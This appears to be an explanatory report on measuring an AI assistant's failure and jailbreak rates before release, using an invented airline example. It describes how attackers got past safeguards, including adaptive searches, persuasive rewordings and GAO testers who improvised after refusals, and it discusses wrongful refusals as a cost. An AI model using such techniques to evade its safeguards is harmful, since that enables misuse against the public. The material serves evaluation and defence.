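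Biroli's evidence is limited to open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Most of the experiments added random noise inside the model's input layer, which a customer of a commercial product can't do, but a check with random changes to characters gave the same pattern.

Both curves also approach 100%, but real ones may not, because a filter might block some requests every time. If a tenth of requests are unbreakable, ASR@N levels off at 90%, and both extrapolations will eventually be too high. Feng and colleagues show how to include a share of unbreakable requests in their model. But 100 attempts can't distinguish an unbreakable request from one that breaks once in 10,000 tries, so the data will be little help in estimating that share.

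A tenfold extrapolation therefore seems reasonable, but a hundredfold one is mostly a guess about the hardest requests. The airline can check its own extrapolation by fitting the curve on 100 attempts per request, then making 1,000 attempts at each of only 30 randomly chosen requests to see whether the prediction holds.

### Attackers who adapt

All of these curves assume that an attacker keeps drawing attempts from the same distribution. They don't model a person who reads a refusal, works out what triggered it and tries something else. Biroli excludes attacks that refine a prompt over several rounds, and SABER's formula assumes that each attempt at a request has the same chance of success.

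In an invented example, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, succeeds at least once about 1% of the time. If the attacker instead learns enough from each refusal to double the chance of the next attempt, the tenth attempt has a 51% chance, and the chance of at least one success rises to about 72%. The first attempt has the same chance in both cases, so a tester who measured only ASR@1, or extrapolated from random draws, would miss the added risk from learning.

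No formula predicts how fast people learn, so the airline has to measure it with people, or with attack programs that respond to the assistant's answers. Each attacker's whole effort then counts as one observation. Suppose the airline gives 20 testers eight hours each to get a convincing phishing email from the assistant. It records when each tester first succeeds and counts those who never do. If six succeed, the success rate within eight hours is 30%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 15% to 52%. The recorded times give a curve as before, with hours instead of attempts on the horizontal axis. After the developers fix what the six found, they need new testers or new goals for the next test.

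### Rates for 2026 models

Automated attackers make much larger tests possible. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used open models to attack three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests, without a human expert. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five other models classified the answer as harmful.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
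|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both of these together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

The table's rows count attempts differently. The adaptive search may try several prompts on a request, but the table counts them as one attempt. Each of the six kinds of fixed disguise counts as a separate attempt. Even if every success with a disguise had been on a different request, the six together would have broken only 1.0% of requests on Opus 4.8, far below the 8.5% for the search. Adapting to the model's answers therefore made a real difference on Opus 4.8. It mattered much less on Fable 5.1, where a single rewording with no feedback did almost as well as the search.

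More than half of the successful searches succeeded at the first of three steps, on both Fable 5 (247 of 477) and Fable 5.1 (364 of 670). These counts differ from the confirmed totals, so they are only a rough guide. Franco concludes that longer searches bring diminishing returns. That is likely, because the easy requests succeed first, but three-step searches don't measure how often an attacker would succeed after 300 steps.

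Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, had the highest combined rate. Part of the gap may be because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two. But a stronger attacker would not easily explain why Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on child safety requests under the same kind of search. These results suggest that a newer version can be weaker against some attacks, so the airline should rerun its jailbreak tests whenever it changes the model.

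Success rates also vary widely by topic, which the overall rates don't show. On cybersecurity requests, the two attacks tried on all three models succeeded 9.2% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.3% against Fable 5. On psychological manipulation, they succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1. The set has between 28 and 599 requests per topic, so the combined rate depends on a mix of topics that no real attacker follows. An airline, for example, would care mainly about the rate for fraud and phishing.

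These tests used the models' standard programming interface, without the filters and monitoring that a company may add to a product, so the rates describe the models under these particular attacks, not an airline's complete system. The tests also probably missed some successful jailbreaks, because the five judges saw only the answers that an initial grader had flagged.

### Four covert tests by GAO

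In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that undercover testers obtained feasible information for planning an attack from all four, in less than 12 hours each. Two of the tests concerned explosives and two concerned the electrical grid. In every test, the platform's safeguards refused requests, removed content or suspended an account, but the testers got past them with common techniques. GAO then checked the information through its own research and with outside experts.

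*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) gives further details from the full report. The testers posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prompts written in advance, which failed on all four platforms. They then improvised in response to the answers and succeeded on all four. If they had stopped after the prepared prompts, they would have reported a success rate of zero.

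The four successes prove that each product had a weakness, but they don't show how often attacks succeed. If the tests had randomly sampled determined attackers, the lowest success rate compatible with four out of four at 95% confidence would be $0.05^{1/4}$, or 47%. For any one platform, with a single test, it would be 5%. But the tests weren't a random sample, because GAO chose the two scenarios and its own staff carried out the attacks. GAO also notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

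The design also rules out ranking the platforms, because GAO assigned two at random to each scenario and did not reveal which was which. It planned to stop each test at the first feasible result, or after 24 working hours without one, so the tests don't show how often a second attempt would have worked. The companies say their products have changed since the spring, but only a new test could confirm that the changes are improvements.

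According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy. Counted by test instead of by response, the jailbreak succeeded against ChatGPT in one test out of one. The two figures use different standards and units, but they are compatible because an attacker can ignore the 322 safe answers and use the other three.

### Wrongful refusals

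An assistant that refuses everything has an ASR@N of zero at any number of attempts, but no customer would use it. A jailbreak rate therefore needs to be reported with the wrongful refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that the system refuses.

A model that refuses more often gets a better jailbreak score, even if it is no harder to jailbreak when it does answer. In Franco's tests, Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of the hostile prompts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to 56.1%. Among the prompts that drew a reply, the adaptive search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 9.7% against Fable 5, so most of Fable 5's advantage against that attack came from replying to fewer prompts. Fable 5 was much more resistant to the persuasive rewording even when it did reply, with a success rate of 0.7% compared with 3.1% for Opus 4.8.

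Staying silent is a good defence against a hostile prompt, and attackers care about the success rate over all prompts, including those the model doesn't answer. But Franco didn't measure whether Fable 5 also stays silent when an honest customer asks something similar, so we can't tell from the results whether it is better at recognising attacks or just more cautious with everyone.

The airline can find out by running the same version of its assistant on both kinds of input. Here are invented results for a filter at different settings, assuming 200,000 legitimate conversations a month.

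| Filter | ASR@1 | ASR@100 | Wrongful refusals | Refused customers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 3% | 60% | 0.1% | 200 |
| Loose | 2% | 45% | 0.3% | 600 |
| Strict | 0.5% | 20% | 3% | 6,000 |
| Refuse everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 200,000 |

The strict filter cuts ASR@1 to a sixth but ASR@100 only to a third, so a test with one attempt would overstate the benefit to the airline of refusing 6,000 customers. To compare two filters fairly, the developers should adjust both until they wrongly refuse the same share of customers, then check which has the lower ASR@100.

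The wrongful refusal rate has to come from a representative sample of ordinary conversations. If the assistant refuses 10 of 10,000 legitimate requests, the 95% interval for that rate is 0.05% to 0.18%. Reviewers need to read only the refusals, and a search for common refusal phrases will find most of them. They then have to decide whether each refusal was wrong, since some are correct, such as refusing to give a customer another passenger's address.

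A random sample will contain few of the requests that a cautious filter is most likely to get wrong, so the developers should add legitimate requests that resemble hostile ones. For example, a customer might forward a suspicious email and ask whether the airline really sent it, or ask how to pack a hunting knife. Because these requests are chosen to be difficult, they are useful for comparing versions but not for estimating how often the filter errs in real traffic.

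Customers also retry when the assistant refuses a legitimate request. If it refuses 3% of these requests at random, almost everyone gets an answer by the second try. If it always refuses the same 3%, asking again doesn't help, and those customers will have to phone. Running each legitimate request three times and counting how many are refused every time distinguishes the two cases.

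## Estimating failures too rare to appear in testing

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1 million. If users then have a billion conversations with the product, it will occur about 100 times. Even if the test finds no failures, the zero-failure bound still allows about 3,000 in the billion. Deployment simulation is limited to more common failures, as Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour at about 0.003% of conversations, or 30,000 in a billion.

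At 2.4 million conversations a year, the airline would encounter a 1-in-10-million failure about once every four years. But a 1-in-100,000 failure would occur about 24 times a year and have only a 3% chance of appearing in a test of 3,000 conversations.

### A line through the ten riskiest inputs

A pass-or-fail test of a single answer will rarely distinguish an input that fails 1% of the time from one that fails once in a billion tries, because both usually pass. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. Some of that increase may be grader error, because more answers give the grader more chances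 to wrongly mark one as harmful.

Jones and colleagues use these small probabilities to predict failures that the test never produced. The tester estimates the per-input failure probability $p$ for every input in the test, then converts it to a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

As $p$ rises from 0 to 1, the score rises from minus infinity to infinity, so a straight line drawn through the scores cannot predict a probability above 100%.

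The tester keeps the ten highest scores and pairs each with the share of inputs that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 inputs, that share is about 1 in 1,000 for the top score and 2 in 1,000 for the next. Ordinary least squares then gives a line

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

where $S(\psi)$ is the share of inputs that score above $\psi$. To find the score that one input in $n$ exceeds, the tester sets $S = 1/n$ and solves for $\psi$:

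$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

The slope $a$ is negative, so the score rises linearly with $\ln n$. Each tenfold increase in $n$ therefore multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor.

Suppose the riskiest 1% of the airline's test inputs have a $p$ of at least 0.1%, and the riskiest 0.1% have a $p$ of at least 1%. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 6.91 to 4.61, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Extending the line multiplies $-\ln p$ by two thirds each time the share of inputs shrinks tenfold, which gives the following values.

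| One input in | $-\ln p$ | Failure probability, $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |
| 10 million | 0.91 | 40% |

The forecast for the worst of 100,000 inputs is about 13%. A straight line through $\ln p$ would instead have given 100% for that input and an impossible 1,000% for the worst of a million.

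The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws tends towards one of three distributions. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, for which the share of draws above a high value $x$ is

$$1-\exp\left(-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}\right)\approx e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}.$$

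The logarithm of the right-hand side is a straight line in $x$, which gives the Gumbel-tail method its name. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. The analogy is a good reason to try the line but doesn't prove that the ten highest scores in a given test already lie on it.

SABER, the jailbreak forecast described earlier, extrapolates to more attempts at the same kind of request. The Gumbel-tail method extrapolates to more inputs.

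### Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk

The same line gives three measures of risk. Worst-query risk is the highest per-input failure probability among $n$ inputs, such as the 13% above. It matters most when people can reuse a bad input. An attacker who finds a prompt that works 13% of the time needs about eight attempts on average to succeed, and can share the prompt with others.

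Behaviour frequency is the share of inputs whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold. To forecast it, the tester starts from the threshold and uses the line to find the corresponding share of inputs. In the example, a threshold of 10% gives one input in about 51,000, or roughly four of the airline's conversations a month.

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the system answers each of $n$ inputs once:

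$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The tester forecasts aggregate risk by simulation, drawing most of the $p_i$ from the measured values and the rarest ones from the line. In the example, the riskiest 1% of inputs would produce about ten failures in 200,000 conversations, so the aggregate risk for a month is practically 100%. About half of those failures would come from inputs that each fail less than 1% of the time. For a leak of customer data, where any single failure does harm, the airline should use aggregate risk, because a low worst-query risk doesn't rule out many failures in total.

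### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each. Generating many answers to every prompt would have taken a lot of compute, so in most experiments they calculated the probability that the tested model would give one fixed harmful sentence. They made each forecast from a small set of prompts and compared it with the result on a much larger set.

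When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% did. A rival method fits a normal distribution to the scores of all inputs, which amounts to assuming that $-\ln p$ is log-normal. The table shows both methods' average errors as factors, converted from the logarithms in the paper.

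| Measure | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk (1,000 test prompts) | 19 | 330 |

The forecasts were off by a factor of 47 on average, even though 72% were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have been off by more than a thousandfold on average. Most of the true probabilities were tiny, and the forecasts missed by less than two percentage points on average, so a thousandfold miss often meant mistaking one negligible risk for another. Still, a developer who makes one forecast can't know whether it is one of the bad ones.

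The direction of the errors is more encouraging. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, and underestimates are the more dangerous error before a release. More test data also helped the Gumbel-tail method but made the log-normal forecasts of behaviour frequency worse. This is presumably because the log-normal curve fitted the ordinary inputs more closely, and they are a poor guide to the extreme ones.

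One fixed sentence is a crude stand-in for harm, because a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked whether each answer contained a key term. On average, the forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5, or 17 percentage points. The factor is small partly because the probabilities were larger, and a forecast of 50% can't be too low by more than a factor of two.

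This version needs at least ten inputs with a measured $p$ above zero. When 100 answers per prompt weren't enough, the researchers sampled 500. If the airline tests 1,000 inputs 100 times each, it has 100,000 replies to grade. Jones and colleagues suggest ending sampling early for inputs that are unlikely to be among the riskiest.

### Where the line goes wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, break the forecast error into parts, one of which is noise from using so few points. Even if the true tail is straight, chance makes the slope from ten points uncertain by a third or more. In the airline's example, changing the slope by a third either way moves the forecast for the worst of 100,000 inputs from 13% to 7% or 21%. For the worst of 10 million, the range is 21% to 59%. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that the usual way of placing the ten points makes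 the line too steep on average, so the forecast tends to be too high. This helps explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates.

The tail may also bend away from the line, making the forecast too low if extreme scores are more common than expected from the line and too high if they are less common. More test inputs help only if some reach far enough into the tail to show the bend.

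The most serious error arises when the test lacks a rare kind of input that occurs in real use. Suppose one airline conversation in 5,000 includes a forwarded email with instructions planted by an attacker. A test of 1,000 conversations has an 82% chance of containing none, but a month's traffic contains about 40. If the test contains none, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary conversations, and the line through them can't be used to estimate failures caused by the emails.

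Something similar seems to happen with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated only eightfold, from 250 prompts to another 2,050, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

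Jones and colleagues generated their prompts with one language model, using the same instructions each time, so the prompts were probably more uniform than real traffic. This may be why the line worked better in their study, although the two studies also used different models and measured different behaviour. Whatever the reason, the WildChat result shows that the airline can't rely on the Gumbel-tail method to err on the side of caution when its inputs come from real customers.

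These estimates assume that test inputs and real inputs come from the same distribution. In a game where users try to extract a password, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the later prompts from the other families, and the squared forecast error rose by a factor of about 4.5. Attackers who change their methods after release would cause the same kind of shift.

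How far a forecast extrapolates also matters. Jones and colleagues extrapolated at most about a thousandfold, because checking a longer forecast would have required millions of prompts. Going from a test of 1,000 inputs to a billion conversations is a millionfold extrapolation, and no experiment has yet shown that the linear trend continues that far.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its highest scores follow the line. On the toxic prompts, one version of this training cut the squared error to about a third while barely changing the model. A company that only rents a model can't do this. Training against a risk score can also lower the score without making the model safer.

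### Searching for failures and correcting for the search

Instead of extrapolating from near misses, a tester can look for failures directly and then correct for having looked. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution $Q$ that favours failures, and gives each one a weight that reflects how much rarer it is in the real distribution $P$:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x\text{ fails}]\right].$$

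This is the same idea as oversampling refund disputes and reweighting them, but with a separate weight for each input. Suppose one kind of input makes up one in a million real conversations, and the tester makes it half of the test. Each such input gets a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or two in a million. If the model fails on 20% of them, failures make up 10% of the test, and the estimated failure rate is 10% of two in a million, or one in 5 million.

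Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on three very small models. The task was to estimate how often a random input would make the model choose a particular token as its next output. The model always chose its most likely token, so all the randomness came from the inputs. They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method was limited to 65,536 model runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

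Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with methods that can estimate a failure rate without finding a failure. The better of these methods splits the model's internal state into two uncorrelated parts and combines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the tester counts how many would produce the rare token. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling.

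Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning its estimates are right on average over many repetitions, but individual estimates can still be far off. For example, a method that returns zero 99 times out of 100 and returns a hundred times the true value once is unbiased. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest outputs because the search finds no input that triggers them. The recombination method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts of the state aren't necessarily independent.

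Parulekar and Liu add a method that approaches the rare event in stages. If a tenth of the model's states pass the first of six thresholds, and a tenth of those that pass each threshold also pass the next, the final event has a probability of $0.1^6$, or one in a million, although no single stage is rare. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat recombination on two of the three models and nearly matched it on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination could do better because it erred towards overestimates. A developer therefore has to decide which error is worse before choosing a method.

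A bigger obstacle to using these methods on a product is that importance sampling requires $P(x)$, the probability of each input in real use. Wu and Hilton could calculate it because they drew every token of the input independently, but nobody knows the probability that a customer will type a particular message about a lost pushchair.

Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes some 10 million random runs. Building the inputs from a template can reduce that number. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used school maths problems whose names and numbers vary. Failures were highly concentrated in certain values. On one problem, for example, gpt-oss-20b made about 82% of its errors when a certain fraction was 2/7. By learning which values cause failures and testing them more often, the researchers needed up to 156 times fewer runs for the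 same precision.

The airline could write a template that varies the fare type, the route and the hours since booking, and weight each combination by its share of real bookings. The estimate would cover questions in that form but not the many other ways customers ask about refunds.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use random numbers to select the words of each prompt. This gives them an artificial distribution of prompts, so they don't need the probabilities of real inputs. Their method works through stages of increasing severity and needs only the model's replies. With as few as 200 evaluations, they could estimate how often prompts from this distribution cause models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to produce far too much text. They warn that the results are for comparing models under controlled conditions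 and don't estimate how often users will encounter the problem.

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to a model's answers, whose probabilities are known exactly, instead of to its inputs. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer using its probability under the original. For a given request, this took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. This approach could greatly reduce the computation needed for the Gumbel-tail method, but only for testers who have access to the model's weights.

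Testing one wording of a request reveals little about how a model will respond to others. Angell and colleagues estimated that rewording one question about spreading xenophobia, without any attempt at a jailbreak, raised Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. They then used estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the rest, and the predictions were good. This was an easy test, because the remaining set was only about twice as large as the first and both sets included rewordings of the same requests.

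### Lower bounds from guided generation

Extrapolation and importance sampling produce estimates that can be too high or too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) instead gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of harm for one fixed prompt.

All possible answers to a prompt form a tree. Each branch adds a token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. If a tester finds two different harmful answers with probabilities of 2 and 3 in 10 million, the total chance of harm is at least 5 in 10 million, whatever the unexplored branches contain. Once part of an answer is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful, so the tester can stop there and add the probability of reaching that point to the total.

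The tree is far too large to search completely, so the researchers compare the model's internal states on harmful and harmless answers and use the difference to choose which branches to explore next. This guidance affects only which branches are searched, and the probabilities still come from the original model. If the guidance is poor, the bound is still valid but too low to be useful.

In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens at an ordinary temperature, the method gave a proven lower bound of 4 in 10 million on the chance of a harmful answer. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers, so its 95% interval ran from zero to 5.2%. Even with both results combined, the upper bound is more than 100,000 times the lower bound. For Phi-4 and a similar request, the lower bound was about 2 in 100 trillion, which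 proves that a harmful answer is possible but is no reason for concern by itself.

The small budget makes the difference between the methods look larger than it would be in practice. The upper limit of 5.2% corresponds to only about 70 sampled answers, and a developer could easily sample thousands from a model this small. Guided generation is most useful when harmful answers are too rare to find that way. It also produces harmful answers that developers can use to fix the model.

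The guarantee depends on the grader. In these two experiments, the grader marked an answer as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names, so it would have flagged a refusal that mentioned one of them. The rule that a harmful beginning makes the whole answer harmful suits data leaks, because nothing later in the answer can undo the release of a passport number. It suits hallucinations less well, because an assistant that misstates a baggage allowance may correct itself in the next sentence.

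### What an upper bound requires

A lower bound on the failure rate can show that a product is too risky, but to show that it is safe enough, the developer needs an upper bound, which has to cover all the inputs and answers that the test didn't reach. Random sampling from real use provides an upper bound, but rare failures require a very large sample. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 10 million conversations, the airline would need about 30 million random conversations without a failure, which is more than 12 years of its traffic.

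Importance sampling doesn't remove the need for so many test inputs unless the tester already knows where failures can occur. Suppose the airline draws a tenth of its test inputs from real traffic and the rest from areas that look risky. A failure that nobody suspected can turn up only in that tenth, so 30 million test inputs are no more likely to reveal it than 3 million drawn at random from real traffic.

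In principle, the tester could also use the tree of answers to get an upper bound on the probability of harm, by adding up the probabilities of the harmless answers and subtracting the total from 1. But each long answer is very improbable. To prove that harm occurs less than once in a million answers, the tester would have to account for 99.9999% of the probability, and the result would hold for only one prompt. Nazeri and colleagues leave the extension to many prompts for future work.

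The airline can get a much tighter upper bound for some failures by limiting what the assistant can do. If the booking tool returns a record only when the customer has logged in to the account it belongs to, the assistant can't use the tool to disclose a stranger's booking. The remaining risk is a fault in the login system or the tool, and engineers can check both without estimating how a language model behaves on unseen inputs.

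## Deciding whether to release

Suppose the airline's reviewers find a wrong answer in 36 of 1,500 randomly sampled conversations, and no data leaks in a separate sample of 3,000. The wrong-answer rate is 2.4%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 1.7% to 3.3%. The airline should expect about 4,800 conversations with wrong answers a month and can't rule out 6,600. Even with no leaks in the sample, the leak rate could still be 0.1%, or about 200 leaks a month. Whether these rates are good enough depends on how much failure the airline will accept, which it should decide before anyone sees the results.

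### Tolerances and upper bounds

A release rule needs a tolerance for each kind of failure, meaning the highest rate the airline will accept. More severe failures get lower tolerances. Developers who choose the tolerances after the test will be tempted to choose ones the product meets.

The airline should compare each tolerance with the upper confidence bound, not the measured rate. For example, an assistant might have a true wrong-answer rate of 4% when the tolerance is 3%. In a test of 100 conversations, it would have a 43% chance of giving three or fewer wrong answers and passing on its measured rate. If the 95% upper bound has to be below 3%, the assistant passes only if it gives no wrong answers, which happens 1.7% of the time. Under this rule, a small test also rejects many good assistants, which gives developers a reason to run a larger one.

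The same test results can lead to quite different decisions.

| Tolerance for wrong answers | Tolerance for leaks | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | Release |
| 5% | 0.001% | Release without access to bookings |
| 3% | 0.001% | No access to bookings, and either staff review of risky answers or a larger test |
| 1% | Any | Delay and fix |

A leak tolerance of 0.001% allows two leaks a month. To show that the assistant meets it, the airline would need about 300,000 conversations without a leak, or six weeks of its entire traffic. Removing the booking tool is quicker and prevents all leaks through it. But this changes the assistant, so the airline has to measure again how often it gives wrong answers.

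A 3% tolerance for wrong answers falls inside the confidence interval, so the test doesn't show whether the assistant meets it. If the measured rate stayed at 2.4%, a sample of about 3,100 conversations would bring the top of the interval down to 3%. But the measured rate could easily come out higher. An assistant with a true rate of 2.4% needs a sample of about 6,000 conversations to have an 80% chance of passing, meaning that the top of its interval is no higher than 3%.

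The airline could instead have staff approve the riskiest answers before customers see them. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) suggests that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable when a person checks its work but inadequate when it acts alone. Checking helps only if the person catches the errors, and *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research showing that people who oversee fast automated systems tend to trust them too much. The airline can measure this by slipping drafts with known errors into the queue and counting how many the staff approve.

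### Multiplying by volume and harm

Suppose 6 of the 36 wrong answers concern refunds. As before, a refund error costs the airline $300 and any other error $5. Over 200,000 conversations, the expected monthly cost is

$$200{,}000\times\left(\frac{6}{1{,}500}\times \$300+\frac{30}{1{,}500}\times \$5\right)=\$240{,}000+\$20{,}000.$$

Nearly all of this cost is estimated from six conversations. If a tenth of the sample was about refunds, the assistant got 6 of 150 refund conversations wrong, an error rate of 4%, with an interval of 1.8% to 8.5%. Across that interval, the monthly cost of refund errors could be from about $110,000 to $510,000.

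The airline still has enough evidence to decide that staff should keep handling refunds. Suppose the assistant saves $3 of staff time per conversation, which is 1% of the $300 cost of a wrong answer. Letting it handle refunds then saves money only if its error rate is less than one percentage point above the staff's. If staff get 1% of refund questions wrong, the assistant would have to get fewer than 2% wrong, and almost all of the interval for its error rate is above 2%.

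For the other questions, by the same arithmetic, an assistant would be acceptable even if it was wrong 60 percentage points more often than staff, because each error costs only $5 and each conversation saves $3. No airline would want that, so the $5 evidently omits some costs, such as those of customers who stop trusting any answer they get. The airline therefore needs a tolerance for the failure rate as well as the cost calculation, to guard against cost figures that are too low.

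### Severe harms and determined attackers

Averages work well for mild, frequent errors. With thousands a month, the total is predictable, and the airline can compensate the customers. For severe harms, an average can be badly misleading. A 1-in-1,000 monthly chance of a $20 million breach has an expected cost of $20,000, the same as the 4,000 minor errors above. But the airline can verify the figure for minor errors within a month, while its estimate of the breach probability could be wrong by a factor of 100 without anyone knowing. A forecast from the riskiest test inputs can help, but its errors are also large.

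A failure rate averaged over ordinary traffic is the wrong measure when an attacker chooses the inputs. If only one customer in a million would accidentally type a phrase that triggers a leak, that phrase barely affects the average leakage rate, but an attacker who learns it can use it 50,000 times in a night.

The tolerance for such harms should therefore be based on what a skilled person can obtain with a stated amount of time, money and access. ASR@N measures one part of this, and timed tests with human attackers measure another. A test in which no attacker succeeds still gives limited assurance. If 20 testers spend eight hours each and none gets a stranger's booking, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of similar attackers who would succeed in that time is 14%.

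Besides tying the booking tool to the customer's login, the airline can lock it after ten lookups a day, so that even a successful jailbreak yields few records. Princeton University makes a related point from safety engineering, that frequent harmless failures may be easier to accept than rare catastrophic ones. It recommends that test reports include the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as the average.

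### Comparing with the current assistant or human staff

If the airline already has an assistant, delaying the new one means keeping the old one's errors. The team should run both on the same conversations, as in a regression test.

Suppose the old assistant gets 45 of the 1,500 conversations wrong and the new one gets 36 wrong, including 25 that both get wrong. Then only the old assistant fails on 20, and only the new one fails on 11. The improvement is 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.1 points worse to 1.3 points better. The new assistant is therefore unlikely to be much worse, though the test doesn't prove that it is better. If the airline had decided to accept a replacement that was at most half a point worse, the new assistant would pass. If each assistant had been tested on a separate sample of 1,500 conversations, the interval would have reached 0.6 points worse and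 the new assistant would have failed.

Comparing the assistant's error rate with that of human staff is fair only if both answer similar questions and the same reviewers grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. Even then, equal error rates may not mean equal harm. An employee who misunderstands a fare rule misinforms the customers they serve, while an assistant may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks.

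### Many tests, repeated looks and later changes

If a product must pass all 20 of its release tests, and each test has at most a 5% chance of passing a system that is over the tolerance, the chance of wrongly releasing the product is also at most 5%. A product that should be blocked is over the tolerance on at least one test, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing that test.

The bigger risk with 20 tests is rejecting a good product. If an acceptable product has a 90% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, it has only a 12% chance of passing all 20. The solution is to use larger samples rather than to drop the tests that the product failed.

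The chance of wrongly passing an assistant grows when a team needs only one success from several tries, as when developers keep the best of 20 prompts. Checking the results repeatedly as data comes in has a similar effect. Suppose the airline checks the 95% interval at five equally spaced points and releases the assistant the first time the top of the interval is below the tolerance. An assistant whose true rate is exactly at the tolerance would pass about 2.5% of the time with one check, but about 7% with five. The airline can avoid this by fixing the sample size in advance and checking once, or by planning the five checks and using a 99% interval at each, which keeps the total at 2.5% or less.

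Test results can also become outdated when the product changes. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on software deployment, attributes most of the company's incidents to new program versions or changed settings. For an AI product, a new help page or a wider permission can matter as much as a new model. Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, recommends listing with each privacy test the changes that require a rerun. For example, a test with a marked private document should run again after changes to the model, the document search, the access rules or the way the product displays links.

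The airline can't review 1,500 conversations again every time it corrects a typo. It could run its small regression suite after each edit and the full test after any change to the model, tools or permissions. Several small edits together also need a full test, because individually harmless changes may cause problems when combined.

### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, the new version first serves a small share of real traffic. Google calls this share the canary and compares it with the rest, the control, over the same period. In its example, a faulty version that fails on 20% of requests serves 5% of traffic, so only 1% of all requests fail, and operators can pause the rollout and return to the old version. They have to plot the two versions' failure rates separately, because a one-point rise in the overall rate is easy to miss.

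The table shows what the airline would learn about leaks if it saw none at each stage.

| Stage | Conversations | 95% upper bound if no leaks | Monthly leaks at full traffic, at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of traffic for two weeks | 1,000 | 0.3% | 600 |
| 5% for a month | 10,000 | 0.03% | 60 |
| 25% for a month | 50,000 | 0.006% | 12 |

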